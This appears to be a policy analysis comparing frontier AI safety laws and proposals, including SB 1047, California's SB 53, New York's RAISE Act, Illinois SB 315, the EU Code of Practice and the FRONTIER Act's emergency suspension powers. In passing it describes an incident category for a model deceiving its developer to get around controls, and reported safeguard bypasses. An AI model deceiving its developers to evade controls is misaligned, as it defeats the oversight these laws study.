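SB 1047 did not mention the formula. It directed courts to consider four factors, which were "relevant but not conclusive": the quality of the developer's protocol, how faithfully the developer followed it, how it compared with the protocols of developers of comparably powerful models, and how rigorously the developer had investigated and managed the risks. The February bill had contained a similar list, which the Frontier Model Division was to turn into proposed jury instructions.

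### Was the standard too vague?

A doctor accused of negligence can point to what other doctors do, but frontier AI developers had no settled custom to point to in 2024. SC Media reported criticism that the bill was "premature" because AI models lacked standardised security frameworks, and quoted a critic who asked who would evaluate reasonable care. Comparing developers with one another would not have helped much at first, because only a handful of companies were at the frontier and their protocols were all new. If all of them had weak protocols, a weak one would look normal, and if one company adopted an expensive safeguard, the others might look careless.

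The Hand formula also needs numbers that nobody has. If the developer's experts think the $20 million safeguard would cut the probability by somewhere between one and ten points, its value is anywhere from $5 million to $50 million, and the formula can't be used to decide whether to buy it. The size of the loss is just as uncertain. For a pandemic that cost $100 billion, the same safeguard would be worth buying if it cut the probability by 0.02 points, or 1 in 5,000. It is hard to imagine a test that could measure such a small change. A cautious company might feel obliged to buy almost any safeguard, while a less cautious one could pick a lower estimate and defend it.

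Hindsight can also make a risk that looked remote beforehand seem obvious, because a jury deciding after a catastrophe knows which of the many possible failures happened. The company's own records may make this worse, because the bill's record-keeping rules would have encouraged engineers to write down their doubts candidly, and those notes would have been evidence against the company.

The bill's supporters replied that developers already had to meet this standard. Their section-by-section summary points out that tort law requires everyone to take reasonable care, and claims that SB 1047 was clearer than existing law. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis, *SB 1047*, cites the provision of the state's Civil Code on injuries caused by a lack of ordinary care. On this view, if the bill were defeated, juries would still judge developers in hindsight, but without a list of factors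 or published protocols to compare.

This answers the complaint about juries well, but only partly answers the complaint about advance planning. An ordinary negligence suit usually requires that someone has already been harmed. SB 1047 would have let the state sue before then, with a penalty tied to the cost of training the model. A developer deciding whether to release a model would have had to guess how a judge would weigh the risk at the time, as well as how a jury might see it after an accident.

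Supporters can also argue that precise rules go out of date quickly, and the bill's history supports this. Earlier versions required developers to specify their tests before training, but Wiener dropped the requirement because developers often work out which tests they need as they go. The Assembly committee warned that models trained with 10^26 operations might prove harmless and smaller ones dangerous. A general duty of care can cover discoveries like these without a new statute.

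An expert agency could have reduced the vagueness by issuing standards and updating them. The February text gave the Frontier Model Division that job, including the power to set more specific requirements under the bill's duties. According to Calvin, Wiener removed the division because of concerns about "excessive institutional overhead", leaving another agency to issue guidance that developers had to consider but did not have to follow. That made the bill cheaper to administer but left courts to settle more of its meaning.

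The objection applies mainly to the duty to choose appropriate safeguards and the ban on release, where it was uncertain what the bill required. These were also the parts that went beyond disclosure. By contrast, a company can easily tell whether it has published a protocol, hired an auditor or reported an incident within 72 hours.

### The argument that it was too weak

In *The Pros and Cons of California’s Proposed SB-1047 AI Safety Law*, Gabriel Weil (2024) supported the bill's safeguards but argued that its liability was too narrow, because developers would be liable only if they failed to adopt the precautions in the statute. Nobody knows how to make frontier models reliably safe, so a company could take every recognised precaution and still cause a catastrophe. The state would then have to prove that the company's measures had been inadequate, which would be "extraordinarily difficult"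 if nobody had yet thought of better ones.

Weil wanted strict liability for harms arising from the dangerous nature of these systems. He compared training a frontier model to blasting or crop dusting, which American law already subjects to strict liability because they remain highly dangerous even when everyone is careful.

In the worked example, a developer under strict liability would still skip the second $20 million safeguard, because accepting an expected bill of $15 million costs less. But it would have a reason to look for a safeguard that did the same job for $10 million. Under negligence it has little reason to look, because a court is unlikely to blame it for failing to invent one. Strict liability would also make the developer count the remaining $15 million when deciding whether to release the model at all.

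Weil proposed compulsory insurance because the damages from a catastrophe could bankrupt the developer. The minimum cover would rise with a system's hazardous capabilities, and a developer would need to find an insurer willing to cover a risky model before releasing it. He also wanted larger punitive damages when a smaller accident showed that a catastrophe had been reasonably likely. In his view, the bill's penalties should have depended on the size of the risk instead of the cost of training.

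Weil responded to the worry about innovation by arguing that a model whose social value exceeds its social cost should still be profitable. That assumes the developer collects most of the value. If a model produced $300 million of benefits and $100 million of expected harm, but the company kept only $50 million of the benefits, the company would abandon it even though it was worth having. Strict liability also doesn't resolve the central uncertainty in this debate, because the developer pays after the harm occurs and someone must still show that the model caused it.

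Weil wrote in May, when the bill still contained the limited duty exemption. His objection applies at least as strongly to the August text, which made it easier for a developer to defend itself by showing it had behaved sensibly.

### Who supported and opposed it

Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, influenced the final wording more than most. According to the Los Angeles Times (2024), its policy lead, Hank Dempsey, proposed in a July 23 letter to Assemblymember Buffy Wicks that the bill hold companies responsible for causing catastrophes and drop enforcement before harm occurred. The legislature accepted part of this, limiting penalties to violations that caused harm or an imminent risk but keeping injunctions and the ban on release. In an August letter to Newsom, quoted by TechYes, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the bill had improved so much that "its benefits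 likely outweigh its costs".

OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill amid concerns that it would hamper innovation, according to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024), while Elon Musk cautiously supported it. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, explained the company's opposition in a letter to Wiener. Martin Casado, a partner at the venture capital firm a16z, called the August changes to the bill "window dressing", SC Media reported.

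The Assembly committee's analysis contains a clearer demand for proof of safety than the bill does. It quotes TechEquity, an advocacy group whose principles would require developers to demonstrate "that their tools do not create harm". As evidence of academic concern about AI, the analysis relies on general warnings from 2023, including the statement on extinction risk signed by Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton. That statement predates SB 1047 and does not address who should bear the burden of proof.

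### The reasons for the veto

In his veto message, Newsom (2024) first objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models. He argued that this could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. This objection had some merit, because the state agency could have lowered the compute threshold but not the $100 million cost threshold. The bill would therefore not have covered a cheap model trained to design pathogens.

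His second complaint was that the bill ignored how people would use a model. He said it did not consider whether a system operated in a high-risk environment, made critical decisions or used sensitive data, and that it applied "stringent standards to even the most basic functions". This is less convincing as a criticism of a bill about catastrophes. A general-purpose model used mostly to draft emails could still help someone make a weapon, and the developer can't know in advance which user will try. Sensitive data and critical decisions matter more for harms such as discrimination and breaches of privacy, which SB 1047 did not address.

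Newsom also wanted regulation to rest on evidence, and said that the bill was "not informed by an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities". He pointed to federal work on national security risks, his own administration's studies of threats to infrastructure, and more than a dozen bills he had signed in the previous month to address specific, known risks. He mentioned the danger of curtailing innovation only briefly in his veto message. Earlier in September, he had said more bluntly at a technology conference that the bill would have "a chilling effect on the industry", as TheWrap's *Newsom Vetoes Artificial Intelligence ‘Safety’ Bill* reported.

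None of these reasons directly concerns proof of safety. Newsom did not discuss the reasonable care standard, the ban on release or the burden of proof, or say that developers could not produce the evidence. The phrase "stringent standards" comes closest, but he was objecting to which uses the standards covered. He wanted the state to have evidence before it regulates, which in effect placed a burden of proof on legislators. He also agreed with Wiener that California should not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, and he called for safety protocols and for clear, enforceable consequences for bad actors.

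The veto is therefore weak evidence about the merits of requiring proof. SB 53, which Newsom signed a year later, may be better evidence of what he found acceptable. He had convened a group of experts, whose report appeared in June 2025, and Wiener intended his new bill to follow it. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) called this a "light-touch approach". SB 53 kept the threshold of 10^26 operations, although Newsom had criticised SB 1047 for relying on size, and added a revenue test that narrowed the heavier duties further. It left out the ban on release, the compulsory shutdown capability, the duties before training and the annual audits.

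## What do the enacted transparency laws require?

California's SB 53 kept the written safety plan from SB 1047. A large developer must publish its plan and follow it, and since January 1, 2026, the state Attorney General has been able to sue a company that breaks its own plan. New York replaced most of its RAISE Act with SB 53's text before the law took effect, and Illinois adopted much the same text and added a yearly audit. The European Union's AI Act comes closer to requiring proof, because many leading developers have signed a code that requires them to explain why they consider a model's risks acceptable, although the developers make that judgement themselves.

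### California's SB 53

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) has two tiers of duties. Every frontier developer must publish a short report with each new model, report critical safety incidents and avoid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Those with more than $500 million in revenue must also write a frontier AI framework, publish summaries of their risk assessments and tell the state about risks from their internal use of models. The penalty clause applies only to these larger companies, so a smaller frontier developer that published nothing would break the law but could not be fined under that clause.

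The framework must describe how the company approaches ten subjects, including the thresholds it uses to decide whether a model could be dangerous, the safeguards it applies in response, its use of outside assessors and the security of unreleased model weights. It must also describe how the company reviews its assessments and safeguards before releasing a model or using one extensively itself. The statute lets the company set the thresholds. Gluck's *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act* notes that neither SB 53 nor the bill New York first passed explicitly required specific tests.

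The company does have to comply with the framework it writes, so what happens when the evidence is unclear depends on the framework's wording. Suppose that in the virology company's small trial, novices with the model completed 8 percentage points more of the laboratory steps than those without it. The margin of error runs from 6 points fewer to 22 points more, and the company's framework defines an improvement of 20 points as dangerous. The company may release the model if its framework bars release only when a trial shows an improvement of at least 20 points, but not if the framework requires a trial to rule out an improvement that large. Either rule would satisfy the statute, and the state has no say in which one the company picks.

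The company has 30 days to publish and justify a change to its framework. Read literally, this rule could let it loosen a threshold on Monday, release the model on Tuesday and explain the change a month later. It would still have to publish its report on the model by Tuesday, and that report could not mislead readers about whether the company had followed its framework. The company therefore can't quietly break a commitment in its framework, but it risks only its reputation if it withdraws the commitment openly.

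This arrangement gives companies a reason to write vaguely. A company can be sued for ignoring a 20-point threshold it committed to, but it would be hard to prove that it broke a promise to "weigh all relevant evidence." Pressure from customers or competitors might lead companies to be more specific, but the statute sets no minimum level of detail.

**Transparency reports.** A developer must publish a transparency report before or when it releases a new or substantially modified model. The basic report covers matters such as the release date, intended uses and restrictions on use. A large developer must also summarize its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, the extent of outside evaluators' involvement and the other steps it took under its framework. It can put all this in a system card, the technical document that many companies already publish with a model. It may redact trade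 secrets and details whose disclosure would endanger security, but it must describe what it removed, as far as it safely can, and keep the unredacted text for five years.

**Internal use.** A transparency report is due only when a company gives outsiders access to a model, but a company may use a powerful model in its own research for months before that. Large developers must therefore send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. Summaries are due every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the company chooses. They are confidential, and the statute gives the office no power to order more tests or halt the internal use.

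**Incidents.** Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the same office. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Three of the four categories of critical safety incident require that harm has already happened. The theft of a model's weights, for example, counts only if it results in death or bodily injury. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The public will see only anonymised totals, which the office must start publishing by January 1, 2027.

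**Whistleblowers.** SB 53 protects employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report a specific and substantial danger, or a breach of the law, to the Attorney General, a federal authority or certain colleagues. The list doesn't include journalists. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel, give monthly updates to anyone who makes a report, and tell officers and directors about reports every quarter, except anyone accused in a report. These protections matter because nothing else in the law gives someone with inside knowledge a way to challenge a misleading summary. An employee who suffers retaliation can sue, but only the Attorney General can enforce the rest of the law.

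SB 53's maximum penalty of $1 million per violation is 0.2 percent of annual revenue for a company just above the $500 million threshold. Developers can meet the law's incident-reporting rule by following an equivalent federal rule, and the law does not apply where federal law pre-empts it.

### New York removed its ban on release

In June 2025, New York's legislature passed a stricter law than California's. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) barred a large developer from deploying a frontier model if that would create "an unreasonable risk of critical harm". Critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, caused by certain weapons or by a model acting criminally without meaningful human intervention. The ban closely resembled the one in SB 1047.

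An earlier New York State Senate print of the bill also required a yearly independent audit, protected employees who reported dangers and required some developers to write a safety protocol before training. Legislators removed all three provisions before the bill passed. They also made it harder to blame a developer for what somebody else did with its model. The earlier print covered harm that the developer's activities made "substantially easier or more likely". The version that passed required the developer's activities to be a substantial factor in the harm, and the harm to be foreseeable and reasonably preventable by the developer.

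The final law also dropped the ban on release. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill on December 19, 2025, after negotiating further changes, and signed those changes on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) repealed the whole article and replaced it with a new one.

| Subject | As passed in June 2025 | As amended in March 2026 |
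|---|---|---|
| Release | Barred if it would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm | No such bar |
| Safeguards | Appropriate safeguards to prevent unreasonable risk | Whatever safeguards the developer's own framework promises |
| Internal use | Covered by the bar, except for training, evaluation or legal compliance | Summaries of any risk assessments go to the state |
| Test records | Detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests | Public summaries of assessments and results |
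| Incidents without harm | Include theft of weights or failed controls, if they show increased risk | Only certain cases of a model deceiving its developer |
| Largest penalty | $10 million, then $30 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Court orders | The Attorney General may seek an injunction | Not mentioned |

New York replaced the ban with California's central mechanism, which will require a large developer to publish a framework, follow it and review its safeguards when deciding whether to deploy a model. The new text contains a legislative finding that safety will depend partly on developers taking "due care", but a finding creates no duty that the state can enforce. SB 53 includes the same sentence.

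Even the June version didn't require developers to prove that their models were safe. If the virology company had released its model, the Attorney General would still have had to persuade a court that the risk was unreasonable. But the inconclusive trial would have been relevant evidence, and the court could have ordered the company to withdraw the model. Under the amended law, the trial is relevant only if the company's framework makes it so. The law preserves other legal remedies, so an injunction might still be available on other grounds.

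New York kept or added some requirements that are stricter than California's. Developers must describe "in detail" how they handle each subject in the framework, which may discourage the vaguest drafting. They must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of determining that it has occurred or having facts that support a reasonable belief that it has. They need the state's agreement to set their own schedule for reporting on internal use. But the amended Act has no whistleblower chapter.

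The largest addition is a new office within the Department of Financial Services, funded by the large developers. It can write rules to implement the Act and may consider requiring more reporting or publication, such as information about what a company did after an incident. Over time, these powers could make New York's disclosures considerably more informative than California's. The office probably can't restore the ban on release, because its rules have to implement the Act and the legislature removed the ban from it.

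### What the Illinois audits will check

Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois' law, SB 315, on July 6, 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The whistleblower rules and the filing requirement start on January 1, 2027, but large developers don't need a framework or an audit until January 1, 2028 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* (2026) notes that the delay gives the AI safety community about a year and a half to develop the necessary auditing expertise.

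The auditor judges only whether the company followed its plan, not whether the plan is adequate. The Illinois Act limits the audit to one section, which requires large developers to publish and follow a framework, publish transparency reports, send summaries of internal-use risk to the state, and avoid misleading statements. The duty to report incidents is in a different section, so the audit doesn't have to cover it.

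An auditor who found that the virology company had skipped a promised trial would also have to report the company's explanation and any recommendations for improving compliance. If the company ran the trial but described an alarming result as reassuring, the auditor could report that too, because the audit covers the section that bans misleading statements. The auditor therefore has a reason to compare the published summary with the underlying results. But if the company's framework allows a large improvement in novices' performance, and the company says so openly, the law gives the auditor no standard by which to fail the company.

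In practice, an auditor checking compliance may also have to judge adequacy. If a framework promises "robust" testing, the auditor would have to decide whether the tests were robust. The auditor's review of internal controls must also cover whether the senior staff in charge have real authority. A company that wants a predictable audit may therefore write more precise commitments, which would counteract SB 53's incentive to be vague, or it might just promise less.

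To keep the audit credible, the Act bars the developer and auditor from having a financial interest in each other and requires the auditor to have experience employing or contracting with experts in frontier model safety. The developer may require the auditor to read sensitive documents on the developer's premises without copying them. The developer must publish a summary of the findings and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it. Illinois doesn't license auditors, but two California bills, SB 813 and AB 1405, proposed ways for California to oversee similar bodies.

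An unfavourable audit report has no automatic consequence. The state can fine a company for failing to have an audit or for breaking its framework, up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The report would mainly give the Attorney General evidence that a company broke its framework. That could be useful, because an outsider who reads only the published framework is unlikely to discover that the company never ran a test it had promised.

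### Europe's self-assessed demonstration

The EU's AI Act covers more models and has special rules for general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning the risk that the most capable models will cause large-scale harm to, for example, public health, safety or fundamental rights. It presumes that a model has systemic risk once its training uses more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks and may argue that its model is an exception. If it can't substantiate the argument, the special rules apply. The developer therefore bears the burden of proof on whether the rules apply, but not on whether it may release the model.

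Developers of these models must test them, including by trying to make them misbehave. They must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. These duties have applied since August 2, 2025, but developers have until August 2027 to comply for models that were already on the market. The Act doesn't set an acceptable level of risk.

The *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, which the Commission published in July 2025, describes in its Safety and Security chapter how a developer should choose a level, but it doesn't set one either. Signing is voluntary. Signatories can rely on the code to show that they comply with the Act, while other developers must show this by other adequate means. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code, xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

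A signatory first writes a framework that covers at least four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. For each, it must define acceptance criteria, normally a series of tiers based on what a model can do. The tiers must be measurable and include at least one that the model hasn't reached. The virology company might define its tiers by how much a model improves novices' performance in the laboratory, and set 20 points as the limit for a model without special safeguards. It would have to justify that limit and give access to the framework to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models.

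The company then runs evaluations on its own model, works out how harm could occur, and estimates the probability and severity of that harm, in numbers or in words. It must normally also bring in independent evaluators, unless its model is similar to one whose safety has been established or it can't find qualified evaluators.

Next the company compares the results with its criteria and decides whether the risk is acceptable. The code deals with uncertainty more directly than the state laws do, because it requires a safety margin that allows for uncertainty in the evidence and the safeguards. With a best estimate of 8 points, a margin of error reaching 22 and a limit of 20, the company couldn't simply report that it was below the limit. It would have to explain why its safety margin was large enough, or add safeguards, run a bigger trial or restrict access. A signatory may proceed with development,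 release or use only if it has judged the risks acceptable. But the company also chooses the size of the safety margin, and a less cautious company could choose a smaller one.

Finally, the company writes a Model Report, in which it must justify its conclusion that the risks are acceptable, describe the safety margin, give the conditions under which the justification would no longer hold, and explain how it decided to proceed. The company must give the AI Office access to the report by the time the model goes on the market. It can sometimes have up to 15 more business days if it provides an interim report first and the AI Office considers it to be acting in good faith.

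The Model Report's content amounts to an affirmative safety demonstration, but nobody outside the company has to accept its argument before release. The company can send the report and launch the model on the same day, without waiting for the AI Office to respond. Wasil and colleagues proposed that the regulator set the limits and judge the evidence, whereas the code leaves both to the developer.

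Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has had powers that make it riskier for a developer to submit a weak argument. It can demand documents and evaluate a model itself or through independent experts, and its access may include the source code. If an evaluation raises a serious and substantiated concern about systemic risk, the Commission can require the developer to reduce the risk. It can also require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The fine for a breach can reach 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with €20 billion in turnover, the maximum would be €600 million.

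An EU official can therefore conclude that a developer's assessment was inadequate. None of the three state laws gives an official or auditor clear authority to do this. The EU judgement ordinarily comes after release, and the Commission has to justify intervening. The model can stay on the market while it does so.

### The four laws side by side

| Law | Who judges whether risk is acceptable | What the public sees | What outsiders verify | What officials can stop | Largest fine |
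|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | The developer | Framework and a transparency report for each model | Nothing routinely; whistleblowers may report problems | No power in the Act to halt a model | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act, from 2027 | The developer | The same, with more detail in the framework | Nothing routinely; a state office may require more reporting | No power to halt a model because of its risk | $1 million, then $3 million |
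| Illinois SB 315, in stages from 2027 | The developer | The same as California, plus a redacted audit report from 2028 | Compliance with the framework and the disclosure rules | No power to halt a model because of its risk | $1 million, then $3 million |
| EU AI Act with the Code of Practice | The developer first; the Commission may disagree later | Summaries of the framework and Model Report where needed to assess or reduce risk | Independent evaluators test many models; the Commission can evaluate any covered model | The Commission can require restriction, withdrawal or recall | 3 percent of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

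The EU arrangement looks weaker than California's only on public disclosure. The AI Office receives far more than a Californian agency does, but the code requires signatories to publish only summaries, and only where these are needed to assess or reduce systemic risk. California requires publication for every new frontier model. Many companies will be subject to both sets of rules, so the public may get the Californian documents while the AI Office receives the longer European ones.

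Regulators have had little time to enforce these laws. New York and Illinois can't enforce theirs before January 2027. California's Attorney General has been able to act since January 2026, and the Commission since August. Neither appears to have fined a frontier developer as of early October 2026.

### The case for starting with disclosure

The best-known argument for California's approach is in the *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), from the working group that Newsom convened around the time of the SB 1047 veto. Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment led the group. The report took no position on any particular bill, but it recommended that the state "trust but verify".

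The reasons for the trust in that formula are that developers know their own models better than legislators do, and that legislators who act too early could lock in the wrong rules. If companies have to publish what they do, the state can learn from the best practices and notice the worst. Researchers, investors and customers can also compare companies, which gives a careful developer some advantage over a careless one.

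Verification matters because companies have hidden evidence of danger before. The working group cited tobacco manufacturers, which knew much more about the harm of their products than they admitted, and energy companies, whose internal research on climate change contradicted their public position. In both cases, governments might have acted sooner if they had seen what the companies knew. The group therefore recommended whistleblower protections, incident reporting and independent evaluation, including legal protection for outside researchers who test models in good faith.

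SB 53 adopted the working group's recommendations on whistleblower protections and public information more fully than its recommendation on third-party evaluations. The working group named all three as the main instruments of transparency. The findings at the start of the California Legislature's text repeat that sentence almost word for word, but leave out third-party evaluations. A large developer must describe its approach to using outside assessors and report how far they took part in assessing each model, but it could truthfully report that none did. Newsom nevertheless presented the law as a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. Illinois has since added an outside check on compliance.

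The tobacco comparison strongly supports disclosure when a company has found a danger and would prefer to keep quiet about it. SB 53's rules on misleading statements and whistleblowers address that problem directly. The comparison applies less well to the virology company, which has hidden nothing and doesn't know whether its model is dangerous. Publishing the inconclusive trial might persuade someone to fund a larger one, but the company could release the model in the meantime.

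A state that starts with disclosure also assumes that it has time to learn. That is reasonable if early failures are small, because incident reports and audits would then reveal problems before they became catastrophic. If the first serious failure could be a pandemic, the state would have much less chance to correct its rules. The narrow definition of a critical safety incident makes this worse. Under the California, New York and Illinois laws, a developer doesn't have to report stolen model weights until somebody gets hurt, even though such a theft is the kind of early warning the system should collect.

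## Can a government stop a model without requiring proof in advance?

A government can let companies release models without permission and still keep the power to halt one it finds dangerous. The California, New York and Illinois laws give officials no such power. But in June 2026 the federal government used export controls against two of Anthropic's models, and Anthropic took them offline for nearly three weeks. The FRONTIER Act, a bill that reached the House the following month, would create a dedicated power to suspend models and require the Secretary of Commerce to justify using it. This power would be weak against a model whose risk is severe but uncertain, because the Secretary could use it only against an "imminent catastrophic risk".

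### Testing by invitation

President Trump's executive order of June 2, 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, told federal agencies to develop a classified process for measuring the cyber capabilities of AI models. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". A developer can choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before its planned release to "other trusted partners". Those partners may get the model before the public does, so the government might see it well over a month before general release.

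An earlier draft proposed 90 days of mandatory testing, according to The Next Web, but the White House scrapped it in May. The final order says that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". This doesn't affect any powers that agencies already hold under other laws, so it falls short of a promise never to block a model.

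The order doesn't say how much risk is acceptable or what should happen if a test goes badly. It also covers only cyber capabilities, so the hypothetical company with the virology model could ignore it.

The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) presents the order as a way to strengthen cybersecurity and protect critical infrastructure while keeping the country's lead in AI. Early access can help with defence even if the tests are inconclusive. A rural hospital or a local utility could use the model to find and fix flaws in its software before attackers had the same tool. This argument works well for cyberattacks but much less well for biological weapons, because nobody can protect a population against a new pathogen in 30 days.

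The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) called the order voluntary in form but noted how much it sets up, including the classified benchmarks and a government-managed review window. A later administration could make the same tests compulsory if Congress gave it the power. On August 3 a White House official confirmed that the government had finalised the voluntary framework but gave no details, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*.

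A second voluntary measure followed on September 29, when Trump and six technology companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed a White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors. The Associated Press described it as an agreement to "self-police", and no court can enforce it. Two weeks earlier, a coalition of advocacy groups had written to Senate leaders that voluntary commitments "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to". In the letter, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), the coalition asked for binding government standards and mandatory independent audits.

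### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department barred Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Fortune (2026) reported that the ban covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's non-citizen employees. Anthropic responded by disabling the models for everyone.

The government did not publish its directive. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) relies on Anthropic's account. According to that account, the directive cited national security authorities, and the government was worried about reported ways to bypass the models' safeguards. Commerce ended the controls on June 30, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls* (2026), and Anthropic began restoring access the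 next day. Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models* reported that the company had added more safeguards by then.

Anthropic had not needed permission to release the models, but once officials objected, the models stayed offline until the department was satisfied. During those weeks the arrangement worked much like an approval requirement, except that there were no published requirements for Anthropic or deadline for officials.

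The main argument against informal vetting is that it can leave developers less certain of what is required than a formal approval system would. Under formal approval, a company knows in advance which tests it must run, and it gets a written decision that it can challenge and other developers can learn from. After the June suspension, a rival with a similar model could not tell how hard to bypass its safeguards had to be, or whether a fix that satisfied Commerce in one case would satisfy it in the next. Unpublished standards also make it difficult to rule out favouritism. The administration had banned Anthropic from the Pentagon in February, and outsiders could not check whether that dispute affected the June directive.

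A formal system, however, would make every covered developer wait for a decision on every model, while the directive affected one company for less than three weeks. Officials may also have good reasons to keep a method of bypassing safeguards secret, but the department could have stated what level of protection it expected without revealing the method.

In a statement quoted in XPR Media's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic supported giving the government the power to block unsafe deployments through a statutory process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

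### Who would check what under the FRONTIER Act

The most detailed attempt at such a process is the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), or H.R. 9925, a U.S. House bill written by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. It sorts the developers of models above 10^26 operations into three tiers and adds duties at each tier.

| Tier | Size over the previous 36 months | Main duties | Routine outside check |
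|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Any | Transparency report for each new model; incident reports within 72 hours | None |
| Large | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | Published framework; registration; regular summaries of risk from internal use | Yearly audit of whether the developer follows its framework |
| Very large | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development | Full access for a licensed verifier | Assessment, at least every six months, of whether the framework and safeguards are adequate |

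The spending test covers some companies that the state laws miss. A start-up that spent $2 billion on training but had only $100 million in revenue would be a large developer under this bill but not under SB 53. If its revenue were $40 million, it would not be a large developer under either. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security could raise the thresholds but not lower them, even if cheaper training methods made smaller models more dangerous.

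The yearly audit closely resembles Illinois's, although the Under Secretary would set minimum requirements for the frameworks. The incident rules go further than the state laws because developers would have to report stolen model weights or a loss of control even if no one had been hurt.

The largest companies would also have to hire an independent verification organisation (IVO), a private body licensed by the government, to judge whether their plans and safeguards achieve "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The bill defines this as enough mitigation for a model's anticipated benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking into account the size and probability of both.

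That is a cost-benefit test, and its results can differ greatly from those of the fixed limits that Wasil and colleagues proposed. Suppose the virology company's model is worth $500 million to society, but it might contribute to a pandemic costing $1 trillion. If the chance is 1 in 100,000, the expected loss is $10 million and the model passes easily. If the chance is 1 in 1,000, the expected loss is $1 billion and it fails. A verifier with only a small, inconclusive trial could not tell which figure was closer, and the bill doesn't specify which end of the range to use. Regulations under the bill could settle that, and it would be one of the Under Secretary's most important choices. A model worth $2 billion would pass even at a 1 in 1,000 chance, which is 100 times Wasil and colleagues' illustrative limit for biological weapons.

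The verifier sends its report to the government and the company at the same time. The company has 14 days to describe what it has done or plans to do about any recommendations, and the verifier then has seven days to say whether that is enough. The company must also publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report. If circumstances change, for example because a model shows a new capability, the verifier must send a supplementary report within seven days of concluding that its earlier approval no longer holds.

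However, the bill does not automatically stop a release if the verifier's judgement is unfavourable. A verifier could report that a model's risks outweighed its benefits, and the company could publish the summary and keep selling the model. The report might deter customers, and could be powerful evidence in a lawsuit after an accident. A suspension would require a further finding that the risk was imminent. If a verifier makes that finding about a very large developer's model, it must refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours.

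### How an emergency order would work

The Secretary could act without a referral and against a frontier developer of any size. An emergency order could suspend a model's development, release or internal use. It could also be narrower, for example ending public access to the virology model but letting vetted laboratories keep using it.

The process begins with a provisional order, which needs only a preliminary determination that the risk exists. The Secretary must normally warn the developer first and give it a chance to fix the problem, but may skip this step if the danger is too close. The developer then has 10 days to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary has 30 days to decide the outcome. A provisional order lasts at most 45 days. To keep the restriction in place, the Secretary must make a full written finding and issue a final order, which lapses after 90 days unless the Secretary makes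 a new finding on the facts at that time.

At the hearing, the Secretary "shall bear the burden of demonstrating that adequate evidence supports the order". This puts the burden of proof on the government, as the middle position requires. But the bill doesn't define "adequate", and the Secretary, or a hearing officer the Secretary chooses, decides whether the burden has been met. Courts may not review the order until it becomes final, except on constitutional claims, so the company might lose up to six weeks of sales before it could put its case to a judge.

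Even then, the judge could set the order aside only if it was unlawful, arbitrary or an abuse of discretion. The court would review whether the Secretary's reasoning was defensible, without deciding the scientific question itself. In the virology case, a careful Secretary could probably defend a temporary suspension by pointing to the upper end of the trial's margin of error and the two broken filters. Another Secretary could look at the same evidence and do nothing, and nobody could compel an order. So when the evidence was uncertain, the developer would have the advantage until the Secretary issued an order, after which the Secretary often would.

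A company that broke an emergency order could owe up to $10 million per violation per day, compared with $1 million for breaking the bill's reporting or audit rules. Anyone who wilfully broke an emergency order could go to prison for up to 10 years.

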